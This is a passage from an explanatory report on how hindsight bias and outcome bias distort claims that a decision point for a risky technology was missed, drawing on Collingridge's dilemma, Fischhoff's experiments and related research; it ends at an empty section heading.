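# Hindsight bias in identifying missed decision points for risky technologies

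## What it means to say that a decision point was missed

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more likely, or more foreseeable, after learning that it happened. Psychologists have produced it in experiments since the 1970s. It matters wherever people look back and assign blame, including in the history of risky technologies. After a technology does harm, historians, journalists and official inquiries often look for the moment when somebody could have changed its course. Writers have named such moments for nuclear weapons, asbestos, leaded petrol and fossil fuels, and some now argue that the corresponding moment for artificial intelligence is being missed.

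In ordinary speech the claim is short: "they could have stopped it then." A decision point, to give the "then" a name, is a period in which identifiable people could choose between courses of action that would send a technology in different directions. A missed decision point is one that an analyst, looking back, says people should have used and did not. Anyone who says this takes on four claims at once, and some of them can be true while others are false:

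1. An option was open, in the sense that particular people had the power to choose differently.
2. Taking the option would probably have changed the outcome.
3. Somebody stated both the danger and the option at the time.
4. The evidence then available set this moment apart from other moments that looked just as pressing.

These claims form the four-part test, a checklist created for this report and not an established instrument. Later sections apply it to particular cases.

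Political scientists have thought hardest about whether an option was open, in their work on "critical junctures". *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines these as fairly short periods in which the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints on political action loosen, so that powerful people have more plausible choices and their choices have larger consequences. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars tend to use such junctures as "bookends, or a deus ex machina", and that many large-scale histories identify a juncture but then explain the result by conditions that were already in place before it. The same complaint applies to technology, because no decision point was missed if rivalry between firms or states would have produced the same result whoever was in charge.

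The probable effect is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Archival evidence cannot settle such a claim directly, but Capoccia and Kelemen consider counterfactual analysis indispensable for studying periods when people had real freedom to choose. The analyst has to name the alternative and trace its likely consequences, since a ban in one country, for instance, may only move the factories to another.

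To establish that a warning was recorded, an analyst needs records that people made before they knew the outcome, such as memos, minutes, letters and forecasts. Memoirs and later interviews are much weaker evidence because they come from people who already know what happened. The record should describe an alternative course of action as well as the danger. A letter warning that a substance is poisonous is less useful to its reader than one that also names a substitute.

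The last claim is probably the hardest to establish. Suppose a ministry receives forty warnings in a year, all from competent people and about equally well argued, and one comes true. A historian who searches the archive knowing about the disaster will find that one memo, and it will look prescient. But unless something in the memo or the data behind it made it stand out that year, the official who received all forty had no better reason to act on it than on the other thirty-nine.

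A moment's recognisability is how far people could tell, from what was knowable at the time, that the moment mattered and what to do about it. The recorded warning and the distinguishing evidence together determine it. A moment can offer an open and effective option and still be unrecognisable. People who missed such a moment lost a real chance, but it is hard to call that a blunder.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A regulator who approves a drug on carelessly gathered data has decided badly even if the drug proves harmless. An analyst who avoids hindsight bias, and so judges correctly what people could have foreseen, can still show outcome bias when evaluating their decision. An intervention window is the period in which an action to steer a technology would still work with acceptable drawbacks.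 It may contain several decision points, so missing one does not close it. Analysts can easily move from claiming that people could have stopped a technology at one point to claiming that this was their only chance, but the second claim needs its own evidence.

### Failing to recognise and failing to act

People can miss a decision point because they do not recognise the danger, or because they recognise it but do not respond effectively. Paul Stares, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that students of foreign policy usually distinguish these as failures of intelligence and failures of policy response. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) treats early warning as necessary for preventive action but, as its title implies, a warning still needs a response.

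The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI regulation, makes the same distinction for technology. Its example of failed detection is the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that halted about a tenth of the early internet when no agency was watching for such programs. Its example of failed action is the birth of the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018. Scientists had debated the ethics for years and broadly agreed on "not yet", but that agreement was not backed by binding rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a harsher form of inaction, which it calls indifference, where a company discovers that its product does harm but keeps selling it because it calculates that the sales are worth more than the likely costs.

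The part of the four-part test that is in doubt depends on whether people failed to recognise the danger or failed to act on it. When they failed to act, the recorded warning is usually easy to find, and the dispute is over whether anyone had the power to act on it and whether acting would have worked. A failure to recognise the danger instead raises the question of what people could have known, which is the judgment hindsight bias distorts most.

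In practice, it can be hard to distinguish a failure to detect a danger from a failure to act on it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center classifies the slow response to COVID-19 in early 2020 as failed detection, but by its own account early warning signs existed and governments hesitated, which could equally be called a failure to act. Organisations are also hard to classify, because "they knew" may mean only that someone in the organisation knew. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that ethically relevant knowledge about a technology is scattered across people in different roles, who often cannot communicate it to one another in a form that others find credible. An engineer's memo shows that the engineer recognised a danger, but to show that the board did too, an analyst has to trace what happened to the warning after it was written.

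### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave a general reason to expect trouble with recognition in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) gives a close account of the argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that both conditions are seldom met at once. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it, and in his words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

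Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could have altered its design and use with little trouble, but they could not have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or how social life would be reshaped around driving. By the time Collingridge wrote, these effects were widely known, but hardly anybody could do much about them. Croy presents the reasoning as a formal dilemma. Either one tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or one reacts to consequences as they unfold, and fails because the technology has become rigid.

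This rigidity is called entrenchment. Investment, habits and interests grow around a technology and make it hard to change. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) lists material investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and users' habits among the things that accumulate. Technologies also come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others.

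In their review of Collingridge's work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) report further obstacles that later writers tend to leave out. Competition narrows the options, because rivals race to perfect the same design. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Large, capital-intensive installations with long lead times make every correction slow. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build big power stations to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows. This can mislead anyone who works from archives, because the planners' forecast will look sound in the record even though the building programme helped to make it true.

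### How far the dilemma holds

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify and question three assumptions behind the dilemma. The temporal assumption is that innovation is linear, with an early and a late stage. They point out that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" meant. The knowledge assumption is that only factual prediction of consequences is worth having. The power or actor assumption is that control comes from outside, from politicians and officials who adjust a technology much as an engineer adjusts a machine.

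They think modern research fits this picture badly. Scientists now pursue technical purposes from the start, so outsiders can examine those purposes and a project's potential long before any product exists, and the researchers themselves help steer the work. Collingridge stated that harms become apparent only after a technology has spread, which their companion paper, *Towards a prospective technology assessment* (2010), calls "only partly true".

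The vagueness about "early" matters most for identifying missed decision points. Because the dilemma doesn't specify when the early stage is, an analyst who knows the outcome can place it wherever an easy remedy happened to be available.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor, argues that the extreme version of the dilemma, that society can never adequately control technological risks, is plainly wrong, because industrial democracies have managed many of them rather well. He keeps the underlying idea that good management needs both knowledge and the capacity to control, and examines how much of each was present in different kinds of cases. He counts the first three kinds in the table as comparatively well managed and the last three as hard to manage.

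| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Some of Parson's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Lags behind, then catches up | Pollutants from combustion |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Incomplete | Strong | Civil aviation, nuclear power |
| Hazard from research itself | Very weak | Very strong, through funding and moratoria | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
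| Newly identified mechanism of harm | Weak and disputed at first | Hindered by large-scale use | Photochemical smog, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Scattered, and in tension with liberties | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
| Loosely defined technology | Weak and uneven | Easy to misdirect or evade | Synthetic biology, AI |

Parson observes that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. A new engine may emit familiar smoke, for example, and chemists can say a good deal about that smoke before the engine sells. He therefore expects newly identified mechanisms of harm to predict difficulty and delay better than new technologies do. He also finds that advocates of control over familiar harms often fail once or twice before they succeed, as the harm grows and remedies get cheaper. If so, the chance to intervene often lasts longer than Collingridge's argument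 suggests, although Parson adds that this holds only where the environment can withstand the delay and the damage does not suddenly become irreversible.

He admits that the cases he counts as successes need careful interpretation. A low death toll over a few decades does not prove that people managed a rare but catastrophic risk well, and he allows that going ahead with the DNA and collider experiments may have been a lucky gamble. Counting them as good decisions merely because nothing went wrong would be outcome bias.

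### Keeping technologies correctable

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought errors were unavoidable but did not conclude that control was hopeless. He wanted decisions that people could correct. He called a decision "corrigible" when a mistake in it could be found quickly and undone at little cost. In practice this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, choosing low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake was unknown, moving in small steps, and monitoring a technology for as long as it was in use.

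The remedy is relevant to hindsight bias because it provides a standard that does not depend on the outcome. A planner can see from the drawings that a plant is enormous, slow to build and useless for anything else, without forecasting the harm it may do. A historian can therefore use documents from the period to check the criticism that the planners should have built something they could back out of. Foreseeing that the plant would cause a particular disease would have been much harder for them.

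Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy argues that the choices that keep the most desirable options open may be easy to identify in retrospect but not while the technology is young. The objection seems right about cost, but it does less to weaken the simpler advice to avoid irreversible commitments when a reversible alternative would serve about as well. Croy also denies that people are ever simply ignorant or simply too late, because reliable prediction is a matter of degree, and recommends that developers make sure at least some of the options they pursue are correctable.

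Other critics see different limits. Genus and Stirling concede that small steps fit poorly with problems such as climate change that seem to call for fast and sweeping action. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) warns that designing for flexibility does not solve everything and may draw attention away from anticipating harms. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, rejects the wish to solve the dilemma at all, because he thinks it treats the future as an object of technical design. A milder version of that worry applies to the open option in the four-part test, since an analyst can overestimate how much control anyone had.

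Even a weakened dilemma complicates claims about missed decision points. Suppose an analyst lists every moment at which a technology might have gone another way and ranks them by how easy it would have been to intervene. The earliest moments rank highest, because nobody had yet built the factories or formed the habits. If Collingridge was right, those are also the moments at which people knew least about the harm. The early chance that looks best in hindsight was then the hardest to recognise. It looks good now because we know the technology spread and did damage, which people at the time did not know. Parson's familiar mechanisms are the main exception. Where chemists or doctors already understood how a substance did its harm, an early moment could be both easy to act on and recognisable, and an analyst who picks such a moment should be able to find that understanding in papers written before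 the damage was done.

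## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of the past

Anyone who searches old papers for signs of that understanding already knows the outcome. Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, pioneered research on how such knowledge affects judgment. According to an interview by Klein, Hegarty and Fischhoff (2017), he did this work in the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were beginning their research on judgment and decision-making. Fischhoff reported three experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

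### Fischhoff's three experiments

Fischhoff's best-known material is a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of its facts favor the British and others favor the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and all but one commander suffered minor defeats.

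In the first experiment, one group of students read only this passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence added that stated one of four possible endings as fact, a different ending for each group. Only one ending was true, so three of these groups read a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage, with their estimates adding up to 100%. The table shows the average estimates for one set of students, with 20 in each group.

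| Ending | Estimate by readers given no ending | Estimate by readers given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but readers who were told a false ending also gave it a higher probability. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with a second set of students, an account of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, readers who had been given an ending thought it more probable than readers who had not. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Believing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and the least likely endings tended to gain most. Only about 2% of readers given an ending put its probability at 100%. Fischhoff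 called this tendency to see a reported outcome as having been more likely "creeping determinism".

The students also rated how much each of the twelve facts in the passage had mattered to the result, on a seven-point scale. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" received an average rating of 5.78 from those who believed the British had won, 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 from those without an ending. This effect may matter more to historians than the change in probabilities, because they spend much of their time deciding which documents are important. Officials who receive dozens of warnings before an event can't use its outcome to tell which ones matter. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, as writing that after the event "a signal is always crystal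 clear".

Raising an estimate after hearing the result can be reasonable. A person who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars, and then hears that they have won a fifth, has good reason to rate their chances higher. Fischhoff also admits that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a war that happened once. His second experiment partly avoids this problem by testing whether people can ignore an ending they have read. He gave 80 students the passages with endings attached and told them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Had they managed this, their answers should have matched those of readers who never saw an ending. Instead, they rated the ending they had read 9.2 points higher on average, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8.

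In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Of the experiments, this one is closest to the work of an analyst of missed decision points, who has to determine what other people could see before the event. Students who had read an ending were either unaware of its influence or unable to undo it, and they overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to others.

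The famous Gurkha passage gave weak results in the second experiment. For two of its four endings, readers who were told the ending rated it slightly less likely, on average, than readers who were told no ending. Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than sampling error. The averages over all the passages are therefore better evidence than any single passage.

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so they can no longer return to their earlier view. He also suggests that people who know the outcome may reason backwards from it, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit may never notice the wrong turns.

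### Replications and the size of the effect

Psychologists often report the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.4, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 times if *d* is zero.

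In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.60. With another 608 people, they repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), in which participants read descriptions of scientific studies. In the original experiment, people who saw the actual results found them less surprising, and more likely to recur if the study were repeated, than people who considered the same results only as possibilities. Chen and colleagues also found this effect, with an average *d* of 0.40.

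In a Brazilian study of 431 people, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues (2025) also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment but found no reliable difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. They report a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, but 0.12 is not in the middle of that range, so the interval probably contains a misprint and is a poor guide to whether the true effect could be zero. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability.

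FORRT, a network that promotes open research, keeps an atlas of replications, and its entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The second failure is a 2024 study by Pinto. Like the study by Seda and colleagues, it has an extension on depressive symptoms, and its main result is reported in almost the same words. The two may well describe the same data, so treating them as independent failures would be rash.

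Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give steadier estimates. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 (a *d* of about 0.35) between knowing the outcome and the judgment people gave, which they called small. They also estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from nobody to a maximum of between 7% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

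*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 measurements from 95 studies and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The effect was larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events or case histories, and larger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A technological disaster is a real event with a bad outcome, so 0.39 may overstate the bias in judgments about such disasters. Publication bias may also have inflated the average, because 83 of the 95 studies were published and journals tend to prefer positive findings.

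One failed replication doesn't outweigh this record, although it does suggest that the effect varies more with the people and materials than textbooks imply. On the whole, the bias is real but modest. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that researchers had found it in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. He worries about its effect on learning, because people who underestimate how much an event has taught them see few surprises in the past and so have little reason to expect surprises in future.

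### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs's research review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) separates three components of the bias. The simplest is memory distortion, in which people misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth measured this in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. They asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People recalled higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

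Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, nothing else could have happened, and foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen the event coming. Psychologists measure both by asking people how much they agree with statements, such as that a share's performance was easy to predict when somebody bought it. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the components of hindsight bias changed independently, but they call the evidence for this sparse.

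For missed decision points, foreseeability matters most, because whether a decision point was recognisable depends on what people could have known. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor who fails to spot a tumour in an X-ray that looks clear to the unaided eye. At a trial, another doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious tumour, testifies that the first doctor should have found it. An analyst who reads a vague memo after a disaster is in the second doctor's position. Psychologists usually ask about foreseeability in the first person ("I knew it would happen"), while the analyst claims that somebody else should have known. Fischhoff's third experiment, on what others had thought, is therefore closer to the historical question than most questionnaires on foreseeability are.

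Hindsight bias also distorts memory, which makes memoirs and late interviews unreliable. A strong sense of inevitability, another component of the bias, makes people less likely to claim that a chance was missed, because they think nothing else could have happened. An analyst can still slip into a narrower version of this belief, in which the disaster was avoidable until one particular moment and inevitable afterwards.

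People sometimes judge a bad outcome less foreseeable after it happens. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, ratings of foreseeability fell more after bad outcomes than after good ones, the reverse of the usual bias. Roese and Vohs think control explains much of this. People in charge protect themselves by saying nobody could have known, whereas bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew all along. Benjamin Netanyahu's disappointed supporters, who had little control over his 1999 election defeat, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. If Roese and Vohs are right, a retired official's memoir may understate how foreseeable a bad outcome was, while a critic's history of the same decision may overstate it, and the midpoint between the two accounts need not be accurate.

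Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which people watched or read about a sequence of events as it unfolded and kept estimating how likely a certain outcome was. Once they knew how it ended, they tried to reconstruct their estimates. They remembered the pattern well, including how steeply their confidence had risen, but they placed each increase earlier than it had happened. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so the result can't be assumed to hold over decades. But if historians make the same kind of error, they will tend to think a danger became recognisable earlier than it did, in the period when Collingridge thought that change was still easy.

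### Judging decisions and precautions

Outcome bias can distort how people judge a decision even when everyone agrees about the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

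Across all such pairs, success added an average of 0.70 points. The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the difference smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Evaluations of the decision differed between the success and failure versions by a *d* of 1.10 when the doctor made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are much larger than those usually found for hindsight bias. Unlike the original students, most participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who said it probably or definitely should not, *d* was still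 0.64, although a group that small gives only a rough estimate.

Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when an evaluator knows little about what the decision-maker knew. This reason for considering the outcome weakens as records of the decision-maker's knowledge accumulate. It did not apply in their experiments, because the students had every relevant fact that the decision-maker had.

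In another of their experiments, which is closer to how people talk about missed chances, forty people judged choices between gambles after learning what the rejected option would have paid. One man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, people rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300. His choice, information and winnings were the same in both versions. Similarly, an analyst convinced that a ban would have worked may judge the people who decided against it more harshly, though in history the analyst can only guess what the rejected option would have led to.

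*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how people judge whether someone should have taken a precaution, a question courts often face. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's rule that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. In the experiment, a city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage. Under Hand's rule, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

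Seventy-six Stanford students watched slides and listened to about half an hour of testimony. Twenty-five of them took part in a planning hearing set before any flood, and 24% of this group chose to hire an operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical evidence at a trial set after a flood, and were told to judge the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision. Of these, 57% held the city liable for not hiring an operator, the same choice most students at the hearing had made.

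The design leaves some doubt about the cause, because a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. Students who blamed the city gave an average flood probability of 17.8%, close to the 15.9% given by students at the hearing who wanted the operator. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match it. They also raise the possibility that the students at the hearing were wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. The experiment cannot show which group was closer to the real risk of a flood. Similarly, when a historian finds past officials complacent, the historian may be overestimating the risk or the officials may have underestimated it.

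### Attempts to reduce the bias

Most of the obvious remedies for hindsight bias fail. Kamin and Rachlinski list several that had failed in earlier research: urging people to try harder, making the task matter to them, rewarding unbiased answers and telling them about the bias. In his review fifty years on, Fischhoff also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Training people to monitor their own thinking did not help either in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. The 399 participants remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been (*d* = 0.36), and this shift did not differ significantly between the groups.

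Expertise protects against hindsight bias only some of the time. According to Roese and Vohs, Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias, although the earlier meta-analysis had found one. Skilled baseball players remembered their predictions of where a simulated ball would land more accurately than novices did. Roese and Vohs suspect that experts improve when they get frequent, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do and political experts do not. Historians of technology are surely more like the political experts, because they cannot test their judgments about what would have happened if, for example, leaded petrol had never been used.

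The most promising remedy is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors who had to give a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might have been correct showed less hindsight bias than doctors who did not, though some bias remained. Slovic and Fischhoff had earlier found the same partial improvement when people explained how an experiment might have produced the opposite result.

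Thinking about other possible outcomes reduces hindsight bias only if people have to explain them. For half of their trial group, Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn participants about hindsight and ask them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. This made almost no difference, as 56.0% held the city liable with the warning and 57.7% without it. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people in the experiments that did reduce the bias had to state their reasons, while their own participants were only asked to think of alternatives and may not have done so.

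Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, describe an experiment by Sanna and colleagues that reused the Gurkha war. People who listed two thoughts about a different ending judged that ending more likely, but people who had to list ten judged it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of listing them as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

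It is hard to estimate reliably how much explaining an alternative outcome reduces hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective, yet Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects. Their comparison probably combines effective methods with ineffective ones, so it does not refute this one, but it is a reason not to expect much from debiasing in general. Munnich and colleagues had all their participants, 112 online workers and 166 students, explain an alternative result, and found little hindsight bias. They suspect that the explaining removed it, but they cannot tell because they had no comparison group that skipped that step.

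Imagining how events could have gone differently can make hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that thinking "if she had trained harder, she would have won" tends to strengthen the bias because it gives the defeat a neat cause. The claim "if the ministry had acted that year, the disaster would not have happened" has the same form.

### From short vignettes to archives

None of these experiments tested historians with years of archival research. The participants were mostly students or online workers who spent minutes on an unfamiliar case and gave numerical answers. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that participants would not know the real outcome. His later review includes historical analysis among the fields where scholars have blamed hindsight bias for practical problems. This is a reasonable application of the research, but it does not measure the bias in historians.

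Historians have some protection that the students lacked. They depend less on memory because they work from documents, they can compare rival forecasts from the same year, and colleagues who know the material can challenge their conclusions. Other parts of their work probably make the bias worse. Historians know the outcome when they choose which documents to read and quote, and the change in perceived relevance would distort their judgment most at that stage. They also write narratives, and Roese and Vohs conclude from several studies that the better the story, the greater the bias. Roese and Vohs add that the bias grows with the time between an event and the judgment, although the studies behind this covered only recent events, such as the O. J. Simpson verdict.

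Historians probably err in the same direction as the students, but not necessarily by the same amount. The 10.8 points in Fischhoff's first experiment are an average over four short passages, so historians can't use that figure to correct a history of asbestos. The bias also doesn't prove any particular historian wrong, because some dangers really were foreseeable. Evidence from the time helps most when it includes a forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth could show that people misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips only because the researchers had kept the original answers. A historian who finds minutes in which officials put a risk at one in twenty can make the same comparison, and has much less need to infer what the officials thought.

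## How analysts choose the moment

Most archives contain no such number, so analysts have to work out from memos and minutes what people could have done. They seldom explain their method, but the usual one is easy to reconstruct. They start from the harm, trace its causes backwards and stop at a choice that seems easy to change. Then they imagine somebody choosing differently and conclude that the harm would not have happened.

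Suppose a solvent poisons a town's wells in 1990 after leaking from old tanks at a factory. The factory used the solvent because a licensing committee had approved it in 1962 by four votes to three. An analyst imagines that if one member had voted the other way, the town would still have clean water, and so identifies the vote as a missed decision point.

Errors can enter at every step. The analyst starts from the harm and so never considers the other close votes of 1962, including those that approved something harmless. Tracing causes backwards produces a single chain of events, but the committee faced many possible futures and didn't know which would matter. Where the analyst stops tracing depends partly on preference, since an inspector could have condemned the tanks in 1985 and a minister could have appointed a stricter committee in 1960. An analyst who imagines a different vote leaves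 out what the company would have done next, such as applying again a year later. The harm might also have happened anyway, because the factory could have bought another equally poisonous solvent.

### Where to stop

Every cause has causes of its own, so tracing backwards has no natural end. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games". In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy summarises Carr's complaint that historians choose their pivotal moments arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and tend to support what they already believed. Levy thinks rules can reduce these faults. He also warns that the last cause in a chain is not always the most important. A dropped pass late in a football game may have caused the team's defeat, but so did countless earlier plays that are harder to remember.

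Writers also differ in what they mean by calling a moment critical. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* attributes this to the lack of a theory of causality in research on critical junctures. The 1962 vote may have been necessary for the poisoning, so that a refusal would have kept the wells clean, or it may only have made the poisoning more likely. Saying "they could have stopped it then" suggests that a decision was necessary for the harm, but the evidence often shows only that it made the harm more likely.

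*Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a volume edited by David Collier and Gerardo Munck, offers a rule for how far back to look. A juncture is critical only if it left an identifiable legacy, meaning a change that would not have happened without it. An analyst can discard earlier events that left no legacy of their own. The rule is useful to historians, but nobody could have applied it during the juncture, because the legacy comes later.

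Capoccia and Kelemen disagree in part, arguing that a juncture can be critical even if the old arrangements survive, provided that people could have changed them, considered doing so and decided against it. Their definition suits missed decision points better, because many of these are moments when people carried on as before.

The analyst also has to find somebody who was in a position to choose. Capoccia and Kelemen discuss an example from the economist Brian Arthur, in which drivers on an island come to favour one side of the road through small chance events, such as dogs running into their path. In France, the authorities introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the standard to much of Europe. The Paris rule may have been a decision point, but the island had one only if some authority could have imposed a rule there.

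### Seeing too few alternatives, or too many

Creeping determinism may lead an analyst to conclude that commercial or military rivalry left nobody a real choice, and so to overlook alternatives that people seriously debated. Imagining an alternative in detail has the opposite effect. A story about a doubtful member, a late-night telephone call and a changed vote is easier to picture than the bare statement "The committee might have refused", so it can seem more likely. It is less likely, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

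The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts move between these positions depending on what they want to defend. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he studied how professional observers of world politics reacted to close calls, which are claims that history nearly went another way. In his first study, the experts tended to reject close calls that threatened their preferred explanations of the past. In his second, they tended to accept close calls after a forecast had failed, because they could then say that the predicted event had almost happened. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity.

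A historian may treat a disaster as inevitable when a plausible alternative would count against a theory they favour, and as easily avoidable when it would support a policy they favour. Because the bias can run in either direction, it is hard to correct with a general rule such as "assume more contingency".

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied the effects of imagination in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). In one exercise, experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and more violent endings had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Some experts first divided the violent endings into narrower kinds, for instance by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. This "unpacking", as psychologists call it, raised the probability they gave to violence as a whole,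 and their probabilities for peace and violence could then add up to more than one.

A total above 1 is impossible, because the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently. With invented figures, an expert might give peace a probability of 0.7, a local war 0.2, a wider conventional war 0.15 and a nuclear war 0.15. Each figure looks defensible alone, but they add up to 1.2. Unpacking had more influence on experts who were comfortable with ambiguity. These experts were also less inclined to defend their theories by rejecting close calls, so open-mindedness protects against that error but makes experts more likely to give probabilities that add up to more than 1.

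The total shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The expert may have overestimated the chance of war, or may still be overestimating the chance of peace because peace is what happened. Even a total of exactly one would not show that the individual figures were right.

Explaining how other outcomes could have happened is the most promising remedy for hindsight bias, but doing it too much can cause the opposite error. Analysts can partly guard against this by writing down a probability for every possible outcome, including the actual one, and checking that they add up to 100%.

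### Changing as little of the record as possible

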